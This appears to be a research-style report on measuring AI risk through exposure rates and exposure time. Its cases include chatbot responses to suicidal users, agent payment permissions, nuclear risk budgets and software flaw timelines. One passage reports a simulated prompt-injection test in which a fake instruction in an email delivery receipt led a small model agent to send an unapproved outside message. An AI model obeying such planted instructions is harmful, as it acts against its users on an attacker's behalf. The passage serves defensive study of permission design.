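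No source directly counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number from ChatGPT's weekly users. They filled in missing months by linear interpolation, assumed that 18% of users were in the US, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. That gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to December 2025 gives about 365,000 people a week, and the researchers counted each person as one conversation.

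The team also used OpenAI's published test results to estimate the rate of bad responses. It put the rate at 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% after an update in October.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful. OpenAI measured the 0.15% figure in 2025, but the researchers applied it to both years. They also cite a survey in which twice as many US adults used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024. If users also became more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure more than tripled.

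The failure rates are even less reliable. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million may be much too high. A constant exaggeration would not affect the trend, but the two rates being compared have different sources. The 60% for 2024 is an input, while the 33% for 2025 is an average of the three test-based rates, weighted by the number of conversations. The falling rate therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests rather than the incident reports.

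OpenAI's other results also show improvement, but by different amounts. The assumed drop from 20% to 8% between the August and October models is a 60% reduction in failures. OpenAI estimated that failures in actual use fell by 65%. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports smaller reductions of 44% and 47% on two self-harm tests.

The comparison with the older GPT-4o model matters more, because the 60% rate for 2024 comes from that model. The researchers' figures imply that the October model gave 87% fewer bad responses than GPT-4o. Clinicians who compared the two models' answers for OpenAI found 52% fewer. If the clinicians were right, and nothing improved before October, the share of conversations with a bad response fell by about 18% over the year instead of 44%, and total harm grew almost 2.5-fold.

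Other chatbots may not have followed ChatGPT. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 suicide-related questions, 100 times each through the public website and 100 times through the interface developers use to build apps. ChatGPT answered directly 64.6% of the time and Claude 78.1%. A direct answer can be a good one, since giving someone a crisis line counts as direct. But for the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous, the models answered directly 4.6% of the time on their websites and 24.8% through the developer interface. A rate based on ChatGPT could leave out much of the danger in apps that other companies build on these models.

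### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues weight their verdict at 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". To get these weights, they gave each estimate an uncertainty factor, using 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means they were 95% confident that the true figure lay between half and twice their estimate. They then used a computer to draw thousands of possible values for the four estimates and classify each set.

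On these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14%, and changes little in the rest. The researchers adjust these percentages before reporting them. They subtract the smaller from the larger to measure how sure they are of the direction, which gives about 68%. They do the same for exposure, which rises in practically every draw, and multiply the two figures, which still gives about 68%. They divide this 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to the draws for each, and assign the remaining 32% to "unclassifiable".

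The 58.6% score is therefore deliberately cautious, and if the inputs are right, the chance that harm per conversation fell is higher. But the researchers chose the uncertainty factors by judgement, and the result is sensitive to the central estimates. With the 18% fall that the clinicians' comparison suggests, the same procedure would assign about 73% to "unclassifiable". The self-driving result is more certain, with 91% for "mitigating", mainly because the team assumed the crash reports were accurate to within 10%.

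### Falling rates and growing harm

On the researchers' own figures, 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024, despite the "mitigating" label. Someone running a crisis service would care more about that increase than about the lower rate. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people should read the classification together with the estimates behind it. They add that a "concentrating" harm at a high level can be more urgent than an "escalating" one at a low level, and that a full analysis would subtract any harm that AI prevents, such as crashes that human drivers would have had. These replies are sensible, but they depend on a dashboard showing the totals next to the label.

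An overall rate can also improve while one group's rate gets worse. Suppose teenagers have a million of the relevant conversations each year, and their share of bad responses rises from 40% to 60%. Adult conversations grow from 3 million to 11 million, and the adult share falls from 20% to 10%. The overall rate drops from 25% to 14%, although chatbots have become more dangerous for teenagers. Most of the widely reported suicides in the case study involved teenagers, and the researchers suggest analysing this group separately. For healthcare, Santoro similarly wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

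The method also obscures timing because it compares one total per period. The researchers concede that it treats a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change, and their self-harm case appears to contain such a spike. Their assumptions imply about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 60%). By July 2025 the figure would have been between 130,000 and 160,000. In December, with seven times as many users as at the start but a failure rate of 8%, it was about 29,000. The annual totals show harm growing by two-thirds, even though the weekly figure had returned to about its starting level by the end of 2025.

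Shorter periods would help, and the method allows any timeframe, but the available data are too sparse. The team's monthly figures are mostly straight lines between a few known points, so they could not show a bad two weeks after a faulty update.

### Deliberate attacks

Rates work best when exposure leaves a record whether or not anything goes wrong, as driving does on a car's odometer. Attempted attacks are harder to count, because attackers do not report them and victims often never notice the ones that fail.

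Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked how many large financial firms suffer data breaches after AI-enabled cyberattacks. They used an annual report by Verizon, a telecoms company that compiles security incidents from many organisations. Among large financial firms, about 87% of recorded incidents were successful breaches in one year and about 96% in the next. Attackers almost certainly succeed less often than that, but firms tend to deal with failed attacks internally and not report them to Verizon. The number of breaches was no more helpful. It fell from 117 to 50 at large firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the sector, and the size of most victims was unknown. The researchers declined to classify the case.

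The researchers also declined to give a verdict on deepfake investment scams, where the choice of denominator could reverse the result. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose about 1.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. The number of American adults online was stable at about 249 million, so complaints per internet user rose. But security companies report that deepfake attempts have multiplied several times over, so dividing by attempts would probably show a falling rate. The researchers suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, but they don't trust the figures enough to say so formally.

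Proponents of exposure rates answer the charge that their method fails here by arguing that "unclassifiable" is a useful finding because it shows which data are missing. Authorities that receive confidential breach reports may already have enough data to answer the question about banks. Proponents also say that even a crude estimate of how many people scammers target would be a better denominator than the number of people with internet access.

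This is a fair defence of the method's honesty, but it also shows how limited the method is at present. Three of the paper's five cases end up unclassifiable. One of those, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, doesn't involve attackers. It can't be classified because police forces don't publish how many searches they run, and because the known cases are too few to support a rate.

Better records would solve the facial recognition problem, but might not be enough for scams. AI makes each attempt easier, so a scammer who once called 100 people and fooled two might now call 10,000 and fool 50. The success rate would fall from 2% to 0.5%, but there would be 25 times as many victims. For deliberate harms, a rate per attempt mostly measures the attackers' efficiency. The number of victims per capita is closer to the public's risk.

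## The case for exposure time as a measure in its own right

Incident counts and incident rates stay at zero until something goes wrong. If an agent holds a payment permission for a year without needing or misusing it, neither figure changes. Supporters of exposure time want to report that year anyway, so that a company can withdraw the unneeded permission before it leads to damage rather than after an incident.

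*What the Exposure Window Really Is*, an essay on computer security, describes exposure as "a state, not an event". On this view, exposure begins when a system becomes reachable in a way its owners don't intend or know about, even if no scan finds it for months. It ends when someone changes the system, which may be long after they close the ticket. A long period without incidents makes a high hazard rate less likely, though a single month without them may tell us very little. The essay therefore goes too far when it argues that a lack of incidents is no evidence of safety.

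A companion essay, *When Exposure Becomes Inevitable*, gives a practical reason to track duration. While access is new, somebody remembers why it exists and can easily remove it. Later, other systems come to depend on it and the people who set it up move on, so removing it might break something. Neither essay includes data, but this is a plausible reason for a dashboard to show the age of each permission as well as the total hours. A hundred permissions held for one week add up to the same exposure time as one permission held for a hundred weeks, but the old one may be much harder to remove.

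### Two payment deployments

An invented example shows what exposure time can add. In deployment A, 200 agents hold a payment permission around the clock for 30 days, which makes 200 × 24 × 30 = 144,000 agent-hours. In deployment B, 1,000 agents hold the permission for 20 minutes a day, or ten hours each over the same 30 days, which makes 10,000 agent-hours. Both deployments have a hazard rate of one wrong payment per 100,000 agent-hours.

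| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the permission | 200 | 1,000 |
| Agent-hours in 30 days | 144,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected wrong payments | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| Chance of no wrong payments | 24% | 90% |

A has 14.4 times as many agent-hours as B and, on these assumptions, 14.4 times as many expected incidents, even though B has five times as many agents.

The difference between A and B would often not show up in incident counts. A has a 24% chance of making no wrong payments in the month (e^−1.44). A has a 73% chance of having more incidents than B, a 25% chance of tying, usually at zero, and a 2% chance of having fewer. Counts are even less informative when incidents are rarer. At one wrong payment per million agent-hours, A would have an 87% chance of making no wrong payments in the month, with the same exposure.

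Counting agent-hours can also show how to reduce the risk. If A's agents need the permission for only 20 minutes a day, as B's do, then 142,000 of their 144,000 agent-hours are unnecessary. Removing those hours would reduce A's expected number of wrong payments from 1.44 to 0.02, if the hazard rate per hour stayed the same.

A manager can rank A first without knowing the hazard rate, because the rate cancels out if both deployments have the same one. To reverse the ranking, B's agents would have to be more than 14.4 times as error-prone per hour. That is possible if B's agents make as many payments in 20 minutes as A's agents make in a day, in which case a manager who counted payments would rank B first.

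### The area under the curve

Security specialists have thought about exposure this way for decades. Schneier (2000) argued in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that a software flaw opens a "window of exposure", which closes only when users have installed the vendor's fix.

Schneier pictured the risk as a curve over time. The curve is flat while nobody knows about the flaw. It can start to rise once someone finds the flaw, rises further after a public announcement, and climbs steeply if somebody releases a tool that automates the attack. After the vendor issues a patch, the curve falls as users install it, though some never do. Schneier wrote that the goal is to minimize the area under this curve.

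Keeping the details of a flaw secret lowers the curve, because fewer people can exploit the flaw. Patching faster narrows the curve. Schneier thought both worked better in theory than in practice. One researcher's silence does not stop another from publishing, and a patch does nothing until people install it. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card details through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, a year and a half after Microsoft had released a patch. Schneier preferred to detect attacks in progress, which was the service his company sold.

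Much of this pessimism arose because no central authority controls the exposure window for software flaws. Agent permissions usually do have such an authority. The company that grants a payment permission can revoke it the same day, without waiting for a vendor or thousands of customers to act. Exposure time may therefore be more useful for permissions than it was for software flaws. It is less useful for a dangerous behaviour in an open model, because the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

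Agent-hours are also an area under a curve, but its height is the number of agents with the permission. Schneier's curve depends on how many people can exploit the flaw, which agent-hours leave out. A hundred payment agents that take instructions only from the finance team have the same exposure time as a hundred that read emails from strangers, although far more people can try to trick the second group. A dashboard could account for this by reporting the two groups separately.

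Other measures of duration can miss most of the area. *SoK* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, defines "time-to-contain" as the time from the start of an incident to its containment. Like the response times on RecordPoint's dashboard, this measure leaves out everything before the incident. The paper also defines "patch half-life", the time it takes for the number of vulnerable deployments to fall by half.

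Suppose 1,000 deployments have a flaw with a patch half-life of ten days. If the number of vulnerable deployments keeps halving every ten days, the total exposure is 1,000 × 10 / ln 2, or about 14,400 deployment-days. Suppose instead that 500 owners install the patch at a steady pace over the first ten days and the other 500 do nothing for a year. The half-life is still ten days, because it doesn't depend on how long the slower half take to patch, but the total exposure is 2,500 + 182,500 = 185,000 deployment-days, nearly 13 times as much.

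### Risk budgets in nuclear power

Nuclear power plants already operate under limits that combine risk with time. A reactor has spare safety equipment, such as a second cooling pump, so it can keep running while engineers repair or service one of the pumps. The plant has less protection during that time, so its licence limits how long each piece of equipment may be out of service, for example to seven days.

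The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures the risk of an outage by how much it adds to the probability of core damage, meaning significant melting of the nuclear fuel:

added probability = added frequency per year × hours out of service / 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011) treats an added probability below one in a million as small for a single outage.

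Some plants may exceed the fixed time limit if they calculate the risk as they go, using NEI 06-09-A, a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* sets out the method's main rules. The operator must restore the equipment before the added probability reaches one in 100,000. If the operator expects it to pass one in a million, they must take precautions, such as postponing other risky work. No outage may last more than 30 days, even if the calculation would allow longer.

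Suppose that taking a pump out of service raises the frequency of core damage by 0.0002 a year. The added probability reaches one in a million after

0.000001 / 0.0002 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours

and one in 100,000 after 438 hours, or about 18 days. Now suppose that a generator also fails at the end of day ten, and the two outages together raise the frequency by 0.0006 a year. The first ten days have used up 55% of the budget. At three times the original rate, the remaining 45% lasts only another 66 hours, so the deadline moves from day 18 to day 13. The rules require the operator to redo the calculation within 12 hours of an unplanned change like this, or sooner if the original time limit is shorter.

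If the pump had added only 0.0001 a year, the calculation would have allowed 36.5 days, and the 30-day cap would have applied instead. The cap limits how far an operator can rely on a risk model that may be wrong.

Plant staff can follow this calculation on a screen. *Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the power industry's research institute EPRI, describes risk monitors, software that shows both the current risk and the risk accumulated over time. Weglian compares the cumulative measures to tanks that fill up. Risk monitors are a good model for an AI exposure dashboard because they show risk accumulating even when nothing has gone wrong.

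Most US nuclear utilities are moving towards limits on cumulative risk, according to Weglian. One reason is that alarms based on current risk can penalise improvement. If the alarm sounds at twice a plant's normal risk, a plant that halves its normal risk also halves the increase needed to set it off. One difficulty with cumulative limits is deciding when to reset the total, which some plants could do every week. An AI dashboard that reset each month would need to show which permissions had carried over, or a permission that was years old would look new.

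The NRC can also penalise an operator for unassessed risk without waiting for an accident. Its *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains how inspectors should grade a plant's failure to properly assess the risk of its maintenance work. They calculate how much core-damage probability the operator overlooked and grade the lapse from minor to red, mainly by that amount. According to the manual, letting a high-risk arrangement continue longer than necessary "will increase the exposure time" and therefore the probability of core damage.

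Inspectors usually can't quantify the benefit of precautions such as making staff more aware of the risk. The manual therefore assumes, by convention, that one or two kinds of precaution cut the risk by about a factor of three, and that three or more cut it by a factor of ten.

### What the nuclear rules add to exposure time

The nuclear rules limit the risk at any moment as well as the risk accumulated over time. NEI 06-09-A bars operators from voluntarily entering any plant configuration with a core damage frequency above one in 1,000 a year, however briefly. A total of agent-hours includes no limit on momentary risk. Letting an agent wire unlimited sums for one minute adds almost nothing to exposure time, but a company might still want to forbid it.

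A limit on each outage does not limit the total, either. The NRC notes that plant licences don't usually restrict how often equipment may go out of service. Ten outages that each add 0.9 in a million would all count as small, but together they would add nine in a million. NEI 06-09-A therefore requires operators to check the combined effect periodically and keep it below one in 100,000 a year. The same problem could arise with agents that receive a permission for a few minutes at a time, thousands of times a month. The company would have to add up these brief grants to know its total exposure.

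The biggest difference is that the nuclear industry has hazard rates by which to multiply exposure time. Plants use detailed models of how combinations of equipment failures could lead to core damage, and base them partly on records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Companies have no comparable model for a payment agent. Nuclear practice is therefore a precedent for multiplying exposure time by a hazard rate, but it gives little support to a dashboard that adds up hours of exposure to very different hazards.

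Exposure time supports comparisons between different durations of the same hazard. The NRC's 2011 guide explains that uncertainties in the risk model have relatively little effect on estimates of how longer outages change risk, because the same errors affect the figures before and after the change. A similar argument applies to deployment A. Cutting its running time from 24 hours a day to 20 minutes a day reduces exposure by a factor of 72, whether the true hazard rate is one per 10,000 agent-hours or one per million.

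### Faults that nobody notices

Safety engineers can estimate average exposure time without a record of when each hazard began. They often have no such record, because protective equipment can fail silently. If a shutdown valve sticks open, for example, nobody may find out until the next test or emergency. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a way to estimate the average from two numbers that engineers do have.

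Suppose that hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, and that engineers test the equipment at intervals of *T* and promptly repair any fault they find. At time *t* after a test, the probability that the equipment has a hidden fault is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). When λ*t* is small, this is close to λ*t*. The probability therefore starts at zero after each test and rises in almost a straight line to λ*T* just before the next. Its average over the interval is

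(1/*T*) × ∫ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

with the integral running from 0 to *T*. A less formal way to see this is that a fault is about equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval.

Engineers call this average the probability of failure on demand, because it is also the chance that the equipment will not work when an emergency comes. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* notes that Rausand's engineering textbook equates it with average unavailability, the share of time the protection is missing.

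*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's health and safety regulator (HSE), applies the formula to a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. If engineers test the valve every four years, its average unavailability is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032, or an average of about 47 days without protection in every four years.

Engineers can also move the valve part of the way every three months without shutting the plant. In HSE's example, this partial test detects failures that make up 0.009 of the annual rate. The other 0.007 still has to wait for the full test, so the unavailability is

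0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 = 0.015

or about 22 days in four years. Running the partial test every hour would barely help, because the faults it cannot detect contribute 0.014 on their own. A company that checks its agents' permissions every week could have the same problem if the check covers only its central login system and misses passwords that engineers have pasted into individual tools.

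With the formula, an AI dashboard could include an estimate of exposure that no log records. Suppose each agent in deployment A has a filter that blocks payments to unapproved accounts and that fails silently about once every five years, so λ is 0.2 a year. With a test every three months, the average unavailability is 0.2 × 0.25 / 2 = 2.5%. Over the month, about 3,600 of the 144,000 agent-hours would have no working filter. Weekly tests would reduce that to about 280 agent-hours.

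HSE warns that the approximation suits only equipment that people rarely need. Engineers want to find the fault in a test before a real emergency exposes it, so emergencies should be much rarer than tests. Many AI safeguards don't meet this condition. If each agent received a fraudulent invoice every day, a broken filter would probably let one through within a day or so, long before even a weekly test. The wrong payment would reveal the fault, so the estimate of unprotected hours would be too high and more frequent tests would prevent little harm.

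### Who makes the case for AI

People who secure agents increasingly treat the duration of a permission as a problem in itself. They usually target standing permissions, which an agent keeps whether or not its current task needs them. *Count the Standing Grants Before You Shorten Them* (2026), a blog post from the software vendor Kovrr, argues that duration is harder to manage than scope. A company decides once what an agent may do, but if the permission persists between tasks, anyone who takes over the agent later gets the same access.

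The usual remedy is to grant permissions only when an agent needs them. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent a stable identity and adding narrow privileges only for the duration of a specific workflow. Microsoft's AI security dashboard lists a company's agents, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that an inventory alone does not change exposure. The alliance adds that most programmes stop at the inventory because its figure grows every quarter, and moving to the next stage would mean reporting one that falls.

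*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and permissions between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Those works contain ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them as circumstances change or let them expire with age. As a result, an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, usually without anything to flag it.

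In finance, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly compares unused permissions to undrawn credit. Banking rules count part of an unused credit line as exposure, because borrowers may draw on it when they get into trouble. In the same way, an attacker may activate a permission that an agent has never used. The paper proposes a "capability conversion factor" to turn unused permissions into realised exposure, and adds up the hazard over every step an agent takes. It also warns that estimates of the hazard rate are weak, because harmful actions are rare and attackers change their methods.

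### A measure of excess permissions

The closest existing AI measure to exposure time comes from *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which counts one "capability-step" for each permission, at each step, that an agent could use but does not need. For example, an agent might read a file, change a setting and then send a message, using a different permission for each step. If it holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unnecessary ones at each of the three steps, for a total of six capability-steps. If it gains each permission when needed but never loses any, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires at the end of its step, the total is zero.

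Yu and colleagues compared four ways of granting permissions across 12 simulated workflows in storage, communication and cloud operations. The table shows the average number of capability-steps per workflow.

| When the agent holds permissions | All excess | Left over after last use |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available, throughout | 117.3 | 13 |
| Everything the task needs, throughout | 26 | 13 |
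| From first use until the end | 13 | 13 |
| Only during the step that needs it | 0 | 0 |

The first three methods leave the same amount of authority in place after its last use. They differ in the permissions that agents receive too early or never need. A company could therefore report a large fall in total exposure by granting fewer permissions at the start of each task, without ever revoking any. Reporting the exposure after last use separately would reveal this.

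These results follow from the rules of the simulation, so they show that the measure works as intended but not how much exposure real companies have. Yu and colleagues also ran a small test in which Qwen2 7B, a small language model, handled a simulated email task. After the agent had sent an approved message, the delivery receipt contained a fake instruction to send another message to an outside address. The agent did so in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It completed its real task every time.

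The demonstration is useful because it shows how tricking an agent can lead to an incident when the agent still has a permission it no longer needs. But it covers only one workflow and one model, and the researchers told the system exactly which permission each step needed. A real company would have to work that out, and an agent that lost a permission too early might fail at its task.

*CreepScope* counts only excess permissions, whereas agent-hours also include the time when an agent needs its permission. Both figures are useful. In deployment A, the company can remove the 142,000 excess hours without losing any work. The other 2,000 still belong in the total because an agent can pay the wrong supplier while doing its assigned job. Yu and colleagues also define a "privilege-time" version, which multiplies each excess permission by its duration and a risk weight. Every step in their simulations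 lasts one unit of time, so they have not yet measured it in hours.

As of early December 2026, no published AI dashboard appears to report exposure time for hazards, meaning how long a known fault or permission was active. Waymo comes close by publishing the miles its cars have driven, but that figure measures distance covered in normal operation. Public trackers that rely on news reports lack the deployment data to calculate exposure time.

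Companies are better placed to start with their own agents, but few have the systems to make every permission temporary. According to Kovrr, almost nobody has made all permissions temporary for non-human users. It advises counting the standing permissions first. If companies also recorded the date of each grant, they could start adding up the hours of exposure.

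## Whether risk grows in proportion to time

Adding up agent-hours treats every hour as equally dangerous. An agent's first hour with a payment permission counts the same as its thousandth, and an ordinary hour the same as the hour after somebody publishes a way to trick the agent. If the hazard rate changes over time, two deployments with the same number of agent-hours can carry very different risks.

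### A hundred short windows or one long one

A company could let 100 agents hold a payment permission for one day each, or let one agent hold it for 100 days. Both add up to 100 agent-days. To compare the risks, the company needs to know how the hazard rate changes while a permission is active.

Reliability engineers often describe such changes with the Weibull model. For a window of length *t*, it gives a cumulative hazard of

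(*t* / scale)^*k*

The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the window. For an agent that keeps its permission after a wrong payment, it equals the expected number of wrong payments. The scale is the window length at which the cumulative hazard reaches 1. The hazard rate is constant if the shape, *k*, is 1, rises over the window if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. Parts that wear out typically have a rising rate, while products whose defects show up early typically have a falling rate.

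With a scale of 100 days, the two options compare as follows.

| Shape | 100 windows of one day | One window of 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 (falling hazard rate) | 10 | 1 |
| *k* = 1 (constant) | 1 | 1 |
| *k* = 2 (rising) | 0.01 | 1 |

At *k* = 2, the long window has 100 times the combined hazard of the short ones. At *k* = 0.5, the short windows together have ten times the hazard of the long one. A different scale would change the figures in the table but not these ratios.

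This is enough to reverse the earlier comparison of two payment deployments. In deployment A, 200 agents held a permission around the clock for 30 days, while in B, 1,000 agents held it for 20 minutes a day. A had 14.4 times as many agent-hours. Its windows were 2,160 times as long as B's, but B had 150 times as many, so A's cumulative hazard divided by B's is 2,160^*k* / 150. A is riskier only if *k* is above about 0.65. At *k* = 0.5, B would make about three times as many wrong payments as A.

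All this assumes that the time that matters for risk is counted from zero in each window. That might be true if most mistakes happen early in a task, but it is false if the danger depends on how long a flaw has been public, because the flaw stays public when a permission is switched off overnight.

The choice of starting point can determine whether a rate appears to rise or fall over time. Lidestri and Rowe (2022), in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, fitted Weibull curves to the time vendors took to patch flaws in operating systems. Measured from the software's release, the shape parameter was 1.26, which means a patch became more likely as time passed. For flaws patched after public disclosure, the parameter was 0.70 when measured from disclosure, so the chance of a patch fell over time. These results describe patching rather than attacks, but incident rates could depend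 on the starting point in the same way.

Total hours can still track risk when the hazard rate changes as a permission window ages. If a company always has the same mix of new and old windows, the average hazard per hour stays the same, so doubling the hours doubles the expected incidents. The total misleads when the mix changes, for example because the company has replaced its standing permissions with short ones.

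### Pack-years

Epidemiologists have long disagreed about a similar total. They often summarise a smoker's history in pack-years, the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking. Half a pack a day for 40 years and two packs a day for 10 years both make 20 pack-years.

Peto (2012), in *That the effects of smoking should be measured in pack-years*, calls the use of pack-years in place of separate figures for duration and intensity "a serious error". In the simple model that Peto defends, smoking adds to the yearly rate of lung cancer in proportion to the cigarettes smoked per day multiplied by the fourth power of the years of smoking. For the two histories, that gives

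40^4 × 0.5 = 1,280,000

10^4 × 2 = 20,000

The long, light habit adds 64 times as much to the yearly rate as the short, heavy one. A hazard rate that grows with the fourth power of time corresponds to a Weibull shape parameter of 5.

Richard Doll and Richard Peto had reached a similar result in 1978 from a 20-year study of British doctors. In their formula, the lung cancer rate rises with roughly the square of the number of cigarettes smoked per day but with the 4.5th power of time since early adulthood. Jay Lubin and Neil Caporaso found in 2006 that the trade-off also depends on how heavily people smoke. Above about 20 cigarettes a day, the same total of pack-years did more harm when people smoked them over more years.

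Agent-hours differ from pack-years because packs per day measure how intensely one person smokes, while the number of agents measures how many separate chances there are for something to go wrong. Doubling the number of similar agents doubles the expected incidents, whatever the value of *k*, as long as they fail independently or at least don't make each other worse. The smoking evidence is therefore a reason to be cautious about how risk grows with duration, but not about adding up agents.

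Despite these flaws, pack-years predict lung cancer. *The Burden of Proof studies* pooled 78 studies and estimated that people with 20 pack-years have about five times a non-smoker's risk, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.8 to 15 times. The estimate rises to 13 times at about 51 pack-years, although each further pack-year adds less risk after about 40. *Risk of lung cancer in relation to various metrics of smoking history*, a study in Montreal, concludes that the simple total is adequate for some purposes, although an index that also accounts for time since quitting performed very well.

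Peto explains why pack-years look like a better measure than they are. Most smokers start at around 15, so years of smoking and pack-years rise together as they age. In Peto's model, the extra relative risk per pack-year then stays between 0.49 and 0.51 from age 50 to age 80, which makes it look like a constant of nature. Peto calls this a "meaningless arithmetical accident". Agent-hours could look reliable for the same reason. If a company's agents all received their permissions in the same month, total hours and the age of the permissions would grow together, and analysts could not separate their effects using the incident record.

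Smoking also shows that danger can outlast exposure. According to Peto, when someone quits, their lung cancer rate stops rising but stays almost constant for more than a decade. Giving an AI agent access could have a similar after-effect. If an agent copies a password into a shared file, a thief could use the password long after the company has revoked the agent's access and stopped adding to its exposure hours.

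### Toxic gases and tiny doses of radiation

Toxicologists had a simple product of their own. Haber's rule, named after the German chemist Fritz Haber, holds that the effect of a poisonous gas depends on its concentration multiplied by the time people breathe it. Later experiments showed that many gases do not follow the rule. In 1986, ten Berge and colleagues proposed raising the concentration to a power *n* that differs from gas to gas:

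toxic load = concentration^*n* × time

If *n* is 2, breathing 600 parts per million for ten minutes is as harmful as breathing 300 parts per million for 40 minutes. Under Haber's rule, the weaker exposure would appear twice as harmful.

For such a gas, intensity matters more than duration, whereas for smoking duration matters more. So no single correction to exposure time can be right for every hazard, and analysts have to estimate the exponents from data on each one.

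Radiation protection raises the different problem of how to add up very small exposures. Collective dose is the sum of the doses that everyone in a population receives. If ten million people each receive 0.01 millisieverts, roughly a day or two of natural background radiation, the collective dose is 100 person-sieverts. At the usual estimate of about 5% extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that would mean five deaths. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, advised in 2007 against calculating deaths this way from trivial doses to large populations. The calculation assumes that risk remains proportional to dose at such low levels, which nobody has been able to confirm.

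Agent-hours have the same weakness when a company grants a permission for a few seconds at a time. A million grants of 3.6 seconds add up to 1,000 agent-hours. If an attacker needs a minute to take over an agent and use its access, these short grants carry far less risk of attack than 1,000 grants of one hour each. But if the danger is that the agent makes a mistaken payment, the million short grants could be much worse.

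### How danger changes over a software flaw's life

Software flaws offer the best evidence on how the danger of a computer hazard changes with time. Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues divided the life of a flaw into three phases in *Modelling the Security Ecosystem*. The first runs from discovery to public disclosure, and the second from disclosure until the vendor releases a patch. The third, the only one the user controls, lasts from the patch's release until the user installs it.

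Frei and colleagues then collected public records on flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007. For 9,243 of them, they could find the date on which someone published an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Only 15% of these exploits were public before the flaw was disclosed, but 78% were public by the end of the day of disclosure and 94% were public 30 days later. Patches from seven large vendors came more slowly, with 43% ready by the day of disclosure and 72% after 30 days. The true availability of exploits was probably higher, because criminals have no reason to publish theirs.

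Symantec's antivirus records from 11 million computers include zero-day attacks (attacks that begin before a flaw is disclosed) on 18 flaws. These attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. Yet attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 targets each in that time. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between two and 100,000. A change in measurement may account for part of this increase, because the records count downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software after it.

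Such a jump in attacks can make exposure time a poor measure of risk. In an invented example, a flaw attracts one attack a day for 312 days, and then 100 a day for the 30 days until everyone has a patch. The last 30 days make up 9% of the exposure time but contain 91% of the attacks.

In recent data, attackers act even faster. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) gives the time to first attack for 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. The last column below gives these figures as a daily hazard rate, assuming that the remaining 15% of first attacks came after day 30.

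| Time since publication | Share of first attacks | Daily chance of a first attack, if none yet |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 36% | 36% |
| Days 2 to 7 | 27% | 9% |
| Days 8 to 30 | 22% | 4% |

The security firm Rapid7 similarly found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (reported by Pogorelec, 2026, in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The publication of demonstration code may matter more than a flaw's age. The security firm CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public demonstration code within 48 hours, and in the fastest case within 35 minutes of the code's publication (reported by Lagonsin, 2026, in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*).

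The table gives the time of the first attack anywhere, so it does not show that an unpatched computer becomes safer with age. Once attackers have a method that works, they can use it on every machine that still has the flaw. For each of those machines, the hazard rate is low at first, jumps when the method appears, and may stay high for months. The harm from each break-in may also depend on time, since *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) contrasts criminal groups that aim for immediate impact with espionage groups that try to stay inside a network as long as possible.

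Heaton's analysis, *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026), seems to contradict all these figures. It covers 1,656 flaws in a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains. The median gap between a flaw's publication and its listing was 272 days, and 46.9% of flaws took more than a year. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) uses the same catalogue but gives a median of only 5.0 days, down from 8.5 a year earlier.

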